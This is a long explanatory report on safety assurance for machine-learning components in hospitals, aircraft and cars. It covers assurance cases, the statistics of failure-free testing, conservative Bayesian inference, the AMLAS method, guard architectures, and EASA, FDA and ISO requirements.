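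A hospital might assess abstention on the ward by comparing the tasks it adds for nurses with the tasks it saves. Each false alert gives a nurse seven tasks, from interrupting her work to resuming it. If a manual check also takes seven, the 50 new checks add 350 tasks and the 20 avoided false alerts save 140, so the nurses have 210 more tasks in about 13 days. If they can finish what they are doing before a manual check, they don't have to interrupt and resume their work, so each check takes five tasks and the net increase is 110. The two deteriorating patients would wait a little longer, so the hospital should set a time limit for the checks.

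A count like this gives a glance at the screen the same weight as a difficult judgement, and it doesn't measure how often people get either wrong.

A fallback mode can also look too much like the normal one. If the ward display switches to fixed alarm limits when the model stops, the patients should stay in the same order and the alerts in the same place, so that nurses don't have to search. But if the display looks exactly the same, a nurse may believe that the model is still assessing everyone. The display therefore needs to show the current mode at all times, and nurses need to know what the simpler mode can't detect.

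### A recommender for aircraft alerts

Errors are harder to contain when a component suggests what to do. A pilot facing several alerts at once might welcome a system that recommends the best response. *A List of Pre-Requisites to Make Recommender Systems Deployable in Critical Context* (Bouzekri, Canny and colleagues, 2017) describes the benefits of recommenders as a transfer of functions from the operator to the system. A recommender can help people perceive information, identify potentially relevant items, or select one item from a list.

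Each further transfer of work to the system leaves the pilot with less information for catching its errors. If the system highlights the wrong gauge, the right one is still in view. If it shows a shortlist without the right procedure, she has to remember that the procedure exists. If it presents only one choice, she can't see the options it rejected.

*Engineering Issues Related to the Development of a Recommender System*, by Bouzekri's group, gives a fuller treatment, with future aircraft alerting systems as a large case study. It describes the engineering of recommenders as still in its infancy and derives requirements for them from critical-system standards and research on dependable computing. Because these requirements apply to different components, the article proposes a generic architecture that divides a recommender into parts. This architecture combines proposals from recommender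 research with existing designs for interactive systems. The article also recommends several complementary modelling methods to meet the full list of requirements.

Dividing the system helps contain failures because engineers can surround the learned part with conventional ones. For example, a program could select the approved procedures that apply to the current alerts, a learned component could rank them, and a fixed rule could check that the aircraft's state permits the top one. The ranker could still put the wrong procedure first, but it could not add a new one. If the screen also showed the next two procedures, pilots could still check the ranking, although reading three procedures would take longer than reading one.

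### Adding an undependable component

In the designs described so far, other parts of the system protect it from the learned component, but the learned component might also protect the system from failures elsewhere. This idea appears in the title of a paper from the EICS 2024 workshops, *Adding a Non-dependable AI Component to Increase Dependability of an Interactive Application*, which Carayon lists in *Publications* as written with Fayollas, Martinie, Navarre and Palanque.

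The idea sounds contradictory, but ordinary fault-tolerance reasoning supports a version of it:

1. The application already works to a known standard without the AI component.
2. The component can add a warning or suggestion but can't block or alter anything the application already does.
3. When the component fails, the user therefore has at least what she had before.
4. When it works, it sometimes catches a problem that everything else missed.
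5. So the application is at least as dependable with the component as without it.

This fits the distinction in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) between requiring an AI to be safe and using it safely. It is enough to prove that the component's errors do no harm in this role, without proving that the component is right.

The third step is the doubtful one. It can hold for the software if the component runs in its own partition and can't slow down or corrupt the rest, but it does not follow for the user, who may respond differently to the old warnings once there are new ones, or relax when the new component gives no warning. The argument therefore also requires that the component catch failures the existing safeguards miss, that its false alarms not weaken the response to other alarms, and that no one be reassured when it gives no warning.

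Suppose the ward had only fixed alarm limits, which detect 12 of the 20 deteriorating patients, and the hospital adds the model, which detects 16. If their errors were independent, only 1.6 of the 20 patients would go undetected on average. But both rely on the same vital signs, so they may well miss the same patients. If the model's 4 misses are all among the 8 patients whom the limits miss, 4 remain undetected. Shared causes of failure reduce the benefit, but the model still detects 4 patients whom the limits would have missed.

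False alarms can remove even this benefit. Suppose nurses used to respond to 95% of the alarms for deteriorating patients, reaching 11.4 of the 12 whom the limits detected. When the model also triggers the same bell, it rings for 16 deteriorating patients, but also for many more healthy ones. If the nurses then respond to fewer than 71% of the true alarms, they reach fewer than 11.4 deteriorating patients, and the ward is less safe than before.

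The result is different if the model has its own, quieter signal. Suppose nurses still respond to 95% of the fixed-limit alarms but to only a quarter of the model's additional true alerts. They then reach 12.4 patients, one more than before. Nurses can distrust an undependable component without ignoring the other alarms, as long as they can tell its warnings apart. However, they have one more signal to learn, and they make extra visits when they follow it.

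So that staff don't take the absence of an alert as reassurance, the model should display nothing when it finds no problem, and the hospital should not reduce nurses' rounds because the model is installed. Keeping up the rounds may be hard, since hospitals often buy such systems partly to save staff time.

The argument no longer applies if the hospital lets the model cancel alarms from the fixed limits. This could remove many false alarms, but it would also make independent errors dangerous, although they are useful when the model only adds warnings. If the two systems' errors were independent, the model would cancel alarms for 20% of the 12 deteriorating patients whom the limits had detected, or 2.4 patients.

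## What evidence can support a claim of safety

Guards, abstention and a separate signal for the model may make the ward safer, but the hospital's safety officer has to decide whether it is safe enough. Engineers usually justify such a decision with an assurance case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as containing claims about the system or its surroundings, evidence such as measurements and experiments, and an argument that connects them. Each claim rests on smaller claims or directly on evidence, and together they support a single top claim.

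### An assurance case for the ward display

"Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the hospital needs a more precise top claim. Dong and colleagues expect many targets for systems with learned components to come from a comparison with average human performance. The top claim for the ward could be that nurses with the display miss fewer deteriorating patients than they did without it, and that false alerts do no serious harm to other patients.

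The hospital must also justify treating this as "acceptably safe", because the display could help most patients and still leave the 91-year-old woman with no fever worse off. Dong and colleagues call such a supporting justification a side-claim.

| Subject | Claim | Evidence that fits | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | The model flags at least 70% of deteriorating patients on this ward | Its outputs on recent patient-shifts from this ward, checked against agreed labels | The supplier's accuracy figures from other hospitals |
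| Interface | Each row shows the latest estimate for the right patient, or a warning | Tests with swapped, late and missing data; long failure-free operation | The model's accuracy; nurses' opinions of the screen |
| User | Nurses respond to at least 90% of true alerts and notice at least half of the silent misses | Observed tests with misses the model has really made; response records after several months | Benchmark accuracy; satisfaction scores; proof that nurses attended training |
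| Whole | Nurses miss fewer deteriorating patients with the display than without it | A comparison of missed patients with and without the display | Any of the other results alone |

Benchmark accuracy appears in the last column for the user because it doesn't measure whether users notice and correct the model's mistakes. For example, a model can be right 99% of the time while the nurses using it miss all of its mistakes.

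Evidence of the right kind can still be too weak to support a claim. The model flagged 16 of 20 deteriorating patients (80%), but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%, so this result does not establish the claimed 70%. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the hospital would need about 250 deteriorating patients, or five and a half months of records from a 25-bed ward.

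The evidence about users has similar limits. If 9 of 15 nurses notice an injected miss, between 16% and 68% of silent misses could go unnoticed on the ward. With 4 silent misses in 1,000 patient-shifts, between 0.6 and 2.7 could go unnoticed. This range does not include the uncertainty about the number of silent misses.

Bloomfield and Rushby want people to examine an assurance case by arguing against it. On the ward, a critic might point out that none of the four claims mentions routine rounds. If managers later cut the rounds, nurses would find fewer silent misses, and the evidence about users would no longer apply. To answer this criticism, the hospital would have to add a claim that the rounds continue and name someone to check it.

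### What failure-free testing can establish

Some failures should almost never happen, such as a row that shows another patient's estimate. For these, testers often run the system until it has handled a large number of demands without failing. If the demands are independent and the probability of failure on each is p, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can claim with 95% confidence that the probability is below p if a system that failed with probability p would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

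(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claimed limit | Failure-free demands needed | Time on a 25-bed ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 4 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 40 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 109 years |

The demands must come from real use, or from a test that reproduces the operational profile. Someone must also be able to recognise a failure. One failure still leaves the claim possible, but raises the number of demands needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 from 2,995 to about 4,740.

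This method can support the claim about the interface, but not the claim about the model, which silently misses a patient every three or four days. Since the hospital can't expect the model to have no failures, it has to estimate how often the model fails.

For the most critical aircraft functions, the target is one failure in a billion hours. To support it with 95% confidence, testers would need about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, of failure-free operation. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that an even chance of another billion hours without failure would require 115,000 years. They add that 1,000 copies running at once would still take more than a century.

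*The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) helped make it well known that demonstrating extreme reliability by testing would take enormously long. It argued that no statistical method avoids these test times. Reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling rate of failures as programmers fix faults, would also need too much testing. Combining several separately written programs doesn't avoid the problem either. Two programs that each fail once in 10,000 demands would both fail on the same demand only once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but testers would have to observe joint failures to confirm the independence, and these would be so rare that the test would again take far too long.

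Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*. If a system has run for T hours without failure, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs for another t hours is about T/(T + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000, but less than a 0.1% chance of another 1.1 million. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such operating experience with good engineering practice and models of the system's structure could support stronger claims, but not claims of one failure in a billion hours.

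Airliners nevertheless fly with certified software and have an excellent safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that, as well as testing the software, aircraft makers analyse in detail what it must do, how it does it and why it should contain no dangerous faults. A learned component lacks most of that analysis, so the 1993 arguments apply more strongly to it.

### What prior evidence adds

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses how likely she considers each one before the test. She then updates it with the test results. But design reviews and past experience rarely justify a complete distribution. An engineer may be able to defend being 75% sure that the failure probability is at most 1 in 100,000, but not a precise distribution.

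Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs only the part she can defend. Of all the priors that agree with her statement, it uses the one that gives the least favourable result. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the simplest case. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure probability is at most ε, and she wants to show that it is below a looser limit b. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, and the rest at b, where an inadequate system is most likely to survive the test. After n failure-free demands her confidence is

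θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε at 1 in 100,000 and b at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence | Failure-free demands needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 75% | about 20,500 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

Good prior evidence can replace much of the testing. An assessor with a prior confidence of 50% needs slightly more test demands than the 29,956 in the ordinary calculation, while one with 95% needs no test. Reviewers should therefore scrutinise the prior at least as closely as the test.

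Leaving details of a prior unspecified can greatly increase the testing needed to support a claim. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start from a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 4,602 failure-free demands, this prior gives a 99% chance that the next 46 will also succeed. They then keep only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges of failure probability: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that agrees with these three probabilities, the same claim needs 46,861 failure-free demands. An assessor who could justify only these three probabilities but used the uniform prior would be basing most of her confidence on assumptions she could not justify.

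Salako and Muhammad also discuss what to do after a failure. Suppose the ward display swaps two rows on demand 100, and the supplier fixes the fault and starts a new count. With the uniform prior, the new count would end at demand 4,702. Starting again assumes that the repair worked and introduced no new fault. Citing earlier work by Littlewood and Wright, Salako and Muhammad explain that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the repair changed nothing. The test would then need 9,229 demands in total, or 52,320 under the conservative prior.

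Assessors can build confidence in a long-lived system in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. They estimate that, given strong prior confidence that a system has no faults, n hours without failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. If a fleet of aircraft will accumulate 100,000 hours in its first year, a 10,000-hour test might therefore be enough to begin service. Ten copies of the system could complete that test in six weeks. The first year's experience would then support a claim about the second, when more aircraft are in service.

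But the strong prior comes from understanding how the system works, so they warn that this reasoning may not apply to learned components. They are more optimistic about systems that pose no immediate threat to life, where carefully chosen training data and protective architecture might provide some prior confidence, and a feasible amount of testing might be enough.

### Retraining, new screens and familiar participants

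A failure-free count applies to one system under one operational profile. If the hospital retrains the model after 2,900 clean demands, the next 95 can't simply complete the count, because the new version might have answered some of the first 2,900 differently. Some confidence can carry over if there is good evidence that the new version is no worse. Salako and Zhao describe work that uses CBI this way, both for replacement systems and for old systems in new environments.

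For the ward system, engineers could run the new model on the old patient-shifts and examine every answer that changed. A better overall score is not enough, because the new model may miss patients whom the old one caught.

A count of the model's own results remains valid when the interface changes, but a count that includes the nurse's response becomes weaker evidence. In the invented usability test, the green tick did not change the model's estimates, yet nurses stopped noticing silent misses. A hospital that adds such a tick therefore needs new evidence about its users and about the system as a whole.

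Testing the same participants repeatedly creates a different problem. Suppose 15 nurses each handle 200 demands in a simulator without a failure. If all 3,000 results were independent, they would support a limit of 1 in 1,000. But a careful nurse tends to be careful every time, so her results are correlated. If the correlation between one nurse's results is only 0.05, the usual correction from survey statistics divides the total by 1 + 199 × 0.05, or about 11. The 3,000 demands then count as about 274 independent ones, which support a limit of only about 1 in 90. The nurses also learn the test, and will be more alert to a miss once they have seen one.

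Salako and Zhao show that an assessor who suspects that test results are not independent may lose confidence in a system as its failure-free run grows. A long run without failures might mean that the system is good, but it might also mean that the test cases were unusually easy or that the checking overlooked failures. On the ward, for instance, the model could look flawless if its worst misses always involved patients who moved to intensive care and whose records therefore left the study.

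The effect is milder if the system may have no faults, as with a simple reactor shutdown system. But if an assessor is 70% sure that it has no faults and 10% sure that successive results are positively linked, the paper's formula implies that failure-free tests can never raise her conservative confidence above about 87.5%. Salako and Zhao don't expect self-driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning, as does the ward model.

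### Estimating a classifier's failure probability from small cells

A test set covers only a few of the inputs that a component will meet. Dong and colleagues try to get more information from it by also testing inputs close to the recorded ones. Their reliability assessment model estimates the probability of misclassification in four steps:

1. They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells. In real image collections, examples with different correct answers tend to lie some distance apart. If the cells are smaller than this distance, all the inputs in a cell should have the same correct answer.
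2. They estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell. To do this, they spread a little probability around every recorded input and add it up, a method called kernel density estimation.
3. They estimate how often the classifier is wrong in each cell by giving it random inputs from that cell. The correct answer comes from the recorded examples in the cell. If there are none, they use the answer that the classifier itself gives most often. A cell whose examples have conflicting labels counts as wrong every time.
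4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its share of real use and add the results. They also combine the uncertainties to obtain an upper confidence bound.

This is the earlier formula for the probability of failure in use, applied to cells instead of single inputs.

Dong and colleagues first try this on an artificial problem that Siemens set, in which a classifier labels points in a square. They divide the square into 62,500 cells. The average error rate is 0.30% if the cells are weighted equally and 0.49% if they are weighted by how often inputs fall in them. The second figure is higher because the mistakes cluster along the boundary between the classes, where many of the inputs also fall.

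On the ordinary test set, however, the classifier was wrong on 1.8% of points. If the test set represents real use, this figure estimates the same quantity, so the gap needs explaining. One possible cause is the rule for empty cells, which treats the classifier's most frequent answer as correct even in regions where the classifier is consistently wrong. A train's detector that never recognises wheelchair users could therefore pass. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong when such regions exist, and suggest having people label more inputs.

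The published upper bound for this example, 0.4899%, also looks too low. With the paper's stated variance of 0.000004, its formula gives a bound near 0.9%. The figures agree only if the column labelled as variance contains standard deviations.

Photographs have too many pixels for anyone to examine every cell, so Dong and colleagues use a network to compress each image into a few features, estimate the operational profile from those features, and test a random sample of cells. They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and to a wheeled robot that reads traffic signs. For the robot, they trained one model to resist small changes in its input, and its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

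Analysts set the component's target by starting from the harm. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they go through the system's data flows and ask what would follow if a value were missing, wrong or too late. For the underwater vehicle, a wrong label on a pipe could cause bad navigation and then a collision. The analysts build a fault tree from such chains of events and use it to derive a tolerable rate of wrong labels from the tolerable risk of collision.

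The cell method works better for images than for patients, because two patients can have identical vital signs even though only one of them deteriorates, and no cell is small enough to separate them. The hospital could still weight its results by how often each type of patient occurs in use, as in the earlier calculation by age group.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's method, AMLAS, covers the whole development of a learned component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*. Developers work through six stages and produce part of the safety argument in each. For the ward model, the work might look like this:

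| Stage | What developers establish | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component's role, its setting and the system safety requirements that depend on it | The model adds alerts, while fixed alarms and rounds continue |
| Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Flag at least 70% of deteriorating patients in every age group, even with one reading missing |
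| Data | Data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced enough for those requirements | Enough patients over 80, with labels from two clinicians |
| Model learning | A sound choice of model and training method, with tests during development | A recorded reason for the alert threshold |
| Verification | Evidence that the finished model meets the requirements on data its developers did not use | A separate team tests it on the latest six months of records |
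| Deployment | Evidence that the system is still safe with the model in place | A trial with late readings, lost sensors and real shifts |

Winther and Fredriksen describe the process as iterative. If the separate team finds that the model misses half of the patients over 80, the developers may have to return to the data stage and collect more records. The guidance provides argument patterns, which are templates for parts of an assurance case that developers fill in with their own claims and evidence. The patterns use Goal Structuring Notation, which shows such arguments as diagrams.

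The AMLAS stages make it harder to forget checks such as whether the training records included old patients. They don't determine how much evidence is enough, and a developer could fill every gap in an argument pattern with weak studies. Winther and Fredriksen also point out that AMLAS covers only the learned component. It can organise the evidence for the first row of the ward's assurance case, but the hospital still has to observe its nurses using the system.

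### Three positions on a task with no simple guard

A driverless car must recognise people on and beside the road. An emergency brake with radar and fixed rules can stop the car for many obstacles, but it can't recognise that a child is about to run between two parked vans. This is a hard case for each of the main views on where to look for assurance.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues are among those who would assure the learned component itself, and Dong and colleagues mostly take the same approach. Both groups think engineers should work out what the whole system needs from the component, turn that into a requirement, and collect evidence that the component meets it. Dong and colleagues add that it would be unwise to study the component without the system around it.

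This position gives the car's makers a way to proceed when no guard is available. They can require the detector to find children at a certain distance, collect suitable images and measure how often it misses them. But there are limits to what testing can show. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at a little over 10 per billion miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, the cars would have to cover about 300 million miles without a fatal accident, which is feasible for a large fleet. If the public expected them to be 100 times safer, the distance would be 30 billion miles. Retraining the detector could also put much of the evidence in doubt.

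Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to trust the learned component as little as possible. Traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical part, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes learned components as "untrusted black boxes" that engineers must check or guard from outside, so the case for safety depends on those safeguards.

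Their model is the nuclear power station. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes if the plant leaves its normal range, and a simple, thoroughly analysed system shuts it down in an emergency. Only the shutdown system needs the strongest assurance. The other two keep shutdowns rare, because shutdowns are expensive and disruptive.

For the car, Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement. One learned system drives, a different learned system watches for danger and intervenes smoothly, and a conventional emergency brake is the last protection. The second system has to keep abrupt braking rare enough for people to tolerate, but it doesn't have to guarantee safety. The arrangement is sensible, but its guarantee covers only the dangers that the conventional brake can detect and avert. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that there are hazards other than forward collisions,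 and that a guard able to recognise more of them may itself need AI, which nobody can yet assure to the same standard. They suggest changing the task where possible, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track.

Winther and Fredriksen call for safe use of AI instead of safe AI. They argue that people usually want AI because it makes a system work better, and that a separate conventional function can often keep the system safe. For example, they suggest that a car could stay in its lane by following a cable under the road instead of using image recognition. If a factory puts an AI in charge of a process that already has an independent safety function, a bad decision by the AI may stop production but should not hurt anyone. This is a reliability problem, which requires much less evidence than a safety problem.

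Some systems have no independent safety function because the ordinary control program also keeps them safe. Winther and Fredriksen would keep that program as a backup and add a monitor that decides when it takes over from the AI. The engineers must then support three claims:

- the monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe;
- the old program can keep the system safe from that point;
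- neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old program fail.

The first claim depends on how fast conditions change. A chemical tank may take minutes to overheat, which leaves time to hand over control. With the child between the vans, there is only a second or two, and no older program exists that could drive the car through a city. Winther and Fredriksen admit that AI is sometimes the only realistic option, as in autonomous driving, and that engineers are then "stuck" if they cannot assure it.

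The two guard-based positions are close, and Bloomfield and Rushby adopted the phrase "safe use of AI" in 2025. The main difference is that Winther and Fredriksen first look for a way to keep the AI out of the safety function, while Bloomfield and Rushby give more attention to systems in which that is only partly possible. Neither position removes the need for evidence about the learned component when it alone can recognise a danger. Engineers then have to combine the positions and accept a weaker claim, restrict where the system operates, or not build it.

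The ward also has no simple safeguard against the model failing to alert when it should. Even if the model only adds alerts to the fixed alarms, safety depends on how nurses respond to both, and Winther and Fredriksen explicitly exclude human-AI interaction from their paper.

The hospital's target is modest enough to test directly. Suppose nurses miss 30% of deteriorating patients without the display and 14% with it, as in the earlier calculation. If patients' outcomes were independent, a study would need about 100 deteriorating patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A 25-bed ward would take a little over two months to supply each group. Using several wards would be better than using one, because otherwise the same few nurses would supply most of the results. The hospital should also repeat the comparison after a year, when the nurses have seen about 3,000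 false alerts.

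## What regulators and standards ask for in aviation, medicine and road vehicles

The hospital would run that comparison voluntarily. Whether a regulator would require anything similar from the display's manufacturer depends on the field and on documents that differ in legal force. Regulations are binding, while standards are usually voluntary, though regulators often accept them as one way of meeting a binding rule. Guidance describes what a regulator expects to see from manufacturers. Most documents specific to machine-learning components are voluntary, and several are still drafts.

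### Why aviation's software standards fit badly

Developers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe. They break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code for each one. They also keep a record that links every requirement to its code and tests, because code that no requirement explains might do something nobody wanted. For the most critical software, they must also show that their tests exercise every condition in every decision the program makes.

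Passing this coverage check reveals little about how a neural network behaves. Its program mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions, so processing a handful of images may execute every line. The network's behaviour depends on a large set of numbers learned in training, and engineers cannot identify which ones implement "find the runway in fog". *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) explains that aviation is turning to machine learning for problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve, such as perception in poor visibility. Nobody can write a full set of requirements for such problems, so more careful record-keeping would not remove the mismatch.

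A new standard, ED-324 (ARP6983 in the United States), is supposed to fill the gap. It comes from a joint committee that the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE created in 2019. The draft was open for comment until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). Slides from August 2025 gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's annual report, published that month, still listed ED-324 among the standards under development (EUROCAE, 2026). Even after publication, manufacturers will be able to rely on it only as far as regulators accept it.

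### EASA's levels and learning assurance

Until then, the most detailed account of what a regulator expects is a concept paper from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Issue 02, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, appeared in March 2024. It sorts systems by how they share work with people:

| Level | Who decides and acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The user, with better information | A display that points out nearby traffic |
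| 1B | The user, with help in choosing | A suggested diversion airport |
| 2A | The system may act, on a fixed division of tasks, while the user oversees it | Automatic configuration for an approach |
| 2B | User and system share a goal and can redivide the tasks | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot |
| 3A | The system, though a person can override it | One operator managing several drones |
| 3B | The system alone | A fully autonomous flight |

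The central idea for the component itself is learning assurance, which extends the traditional assurance process to data and training. Developers must show that their data are correct and representative, that the model performs well enough on data it was not trained on, and that it is robust in all foreseeable conditions. They must also define the conditions in which it may operate.

The methods for showing this are immature, as EASA's own research project found. The *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) identified more than 15 factors that influence whether a dataset is complete and representative. No method tested in the project could isolate even a subset of these factors, so experts still have to interpret the results. One test case was a program that transcribes air traffic controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% wrong words. At that rate, if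 errors were independent, about 65% of ten-word instructions would contain at least one. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a wrong altitude might not be, and the target gives both the same weight.

EASA will at first accept supervised learning only in items below the two highest assurance levels, which are for software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Pai's sign detector would probably qualify, because its loss counts as a minor failure. EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items within a learned component, whereas in conventional designs engineers can sometimes justify a lower level for each part because another part backs it up. This restriction seems sensible because learned components often fail on the same inputs, though EASA expects to revisit it as experience grows.

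Developers who can't fully meet the objectives for learning assurance or explainability may add what the agency calls safety risk mitigation. The main example is a monitor that disables the learned component and hands over to a conventional backup. Developers can also let the user switch the component off, but this helps only if the user realises that the component is wrong.

EASA's concept paper is not binding, and the agency describes its objectives as neither definitive nor detailed guidance. The objectives can still bind a particular manufacturer, because EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

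In November 2025 EASA published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, containing general specifications for trustworthy AI that respond to the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA plans a second proposal to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had not yet responded to them. EASA (2026) also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds Level 3 and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. Comments on it closed on 12 August 2026.

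### What EASA asks about pilots and controllers

EASA's human-factors objectives build on an existing cockpit specification, CS 25.1302, which requires manufacturers of large aeroplanes to design the flight deck to prevent crew errors as far as possible and help the crew manage those that still occur. EASA considers this specification enough for a Level 1A system because, it argues, such a system does not change how people work. That reasoning is doubtful for a display that points out traffic. If the display usually finds every aircraft, pilots may search the sky less carefully when it shows nothing, as some mammogram readers seem to have done with unmarked images.

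From Level 1B, EASA requires explanations to help the user judge whether an output is appropriate. The system should also monitor its confidence and whether its inputs and outputs stay within specified limits. Users must learn procedures for responding to the monitoring results, and the system must warn them of unsafe conditions in time to act. For the human-AI teams of Level 2, the system should also diagnose a failure, report it to the user and propose a solution.

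These measures work only if the system detects its own errors. Suppose a landing aid places the runway 30 metres too far left, with high confidence, in an image that looks ordinary. No monitor raises a warning, so the system has no detected failure to explain and the pilot has no special procedure to follow. Most of the error-management objectives concern the user's mistakes, such as typing letters in a number field, rather than the system's.

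Two passages from EASA come close to asking for a test of the user and the component together. To prevent teamwork errors, EASA expects user trials to show that the system's representation of the situation matches the user's understanding. If a system replaces one of two people, cross-checking should also remain at least as effective as it was between the two people. The natural test would be to deliberately introduce errors into the system's output and count how often the remaining person notices. But EASA does not specify such a test, and it lists both expectations among its anticipated ways of meeting a broader objective.

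Despite this omission, EASA is concerned about over-reliance. The concept paper lists it first among the ways AI could lead to new errors, and EASA expects people to accept wrong outputs more often as systems move from Level 1B to 2B. EASA's slides of November 2025 show that the agency moved over-reliance from its ethics objectives to human factors when it prepared the NPA. This is an improvement, because human-factors specialists are used to testing such things with pilots. In a paper for a regional conference in September 2026, EASA (2026) wrote that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations as well as normal ones.

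### Medicine

In the United States, software that analyses vital signs to warn of a life-threatening condition generally counts as a medical device, so the ward display would probably need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft guidance the FDA issued in January 2025, describes what an application for such a device should contain. FDA guidance of this kind is not binding, even when final, but a company that doesn't follow it has to persuade reviewers some other way.

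For the machine-learning component, the FDA recommends test data that are independent of the training data and represent the intended patients. Manufacturers should also report results for relevant subgroups and state the uncertainty. The ward model's overall figure is 80%, but subgroup results would show that it catches only 2 of the 4 deteriorating patients aged over 80, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 93%. A reviewer would probably ask for test data from more patients in this age group.

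The draft treats missing or unclear information in the interface as a risk that manufacturers should assess. It also refers to the FDA's 2016 guidance on human factors, which recommends validation (summative) tests of the critical tasks with at least 15 people from each distinct group of users.

Whether it covers silent misses depends on how the manufacturer describes the nurse's job. If the list of tasks includes "notice that a patient with a normal row is ill", a mistake could clearly cause serious harm, so the task is critical and the manufacturer should test it. But all 15 nurses could pass without seeing a wrong row if the only tasks listed are "read the row" and "respond to alerts". The FDA's reviewers can object to such a list only if they notice the missing task.

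US rules go further for medical image analysers, software that marks suspicious regions of an image for a clinician. A federal regulation (21 CFR 892.2070) requires manufacturers to show that the device improves clinicians' performance in reading images. They usually do this by having the same clinicians read a set of cases with and without the software. The requirement is binding, and it applies to the performance of the clinician and the component together.

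Such a study still measures average performance, which can hide losses on difficult cases, as in the British mammography trial. Reporting the same readings separately for cases where the software was right and where it was wrong would take almost no extra work, although a study of ordinary size might contain few wrong outputs.

The reasoning behind such studies also applies beyond imaging. In *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development* (2021), the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts advised developers to focus on the performance of the "Human-AI team", not just the model in isolation. But these are guiding principles, and no equivalent of the image-analyser regulation covers a ward display that predicts patient deterioration.

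Manufacturers would ordinarily have to consider whether to submit a new application whenever retraining could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed them to seek advance approval for a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely effects. For the ward model, a plan might permit retraining every six months on recent records, provided the new version still flags at least 70% of deteriorating patients in every age group.

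Manufacturers have good reason to want such plans, because having to apply separately for every update would discourage them from correcting a model that has drifted. But an updated model could meet the 70% limit and still miss different patients than the old one did, so a good plan would also specify which kinds of change require another test with nurses.

### Road vehicles

Three ISO documents cover different ways in which a car can be dangerous. One of them, ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018), covers malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by its severity, by how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and by how easily the driver or others involved could avoid that harm, which is called controllability. Together, the three ratings determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, on a scale from A to D.

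The engineering requirements depend partly on controllability, the assumed share of drivers who could avoid harm. For a potentially fatal hazard in a very common situation, the standard requires level D if that share is below 90%, level C if it is at least 90% but below 99%, and level B if it is 99% or more. Overestimating this share therefore weakens the safety requirements for the vehicle.

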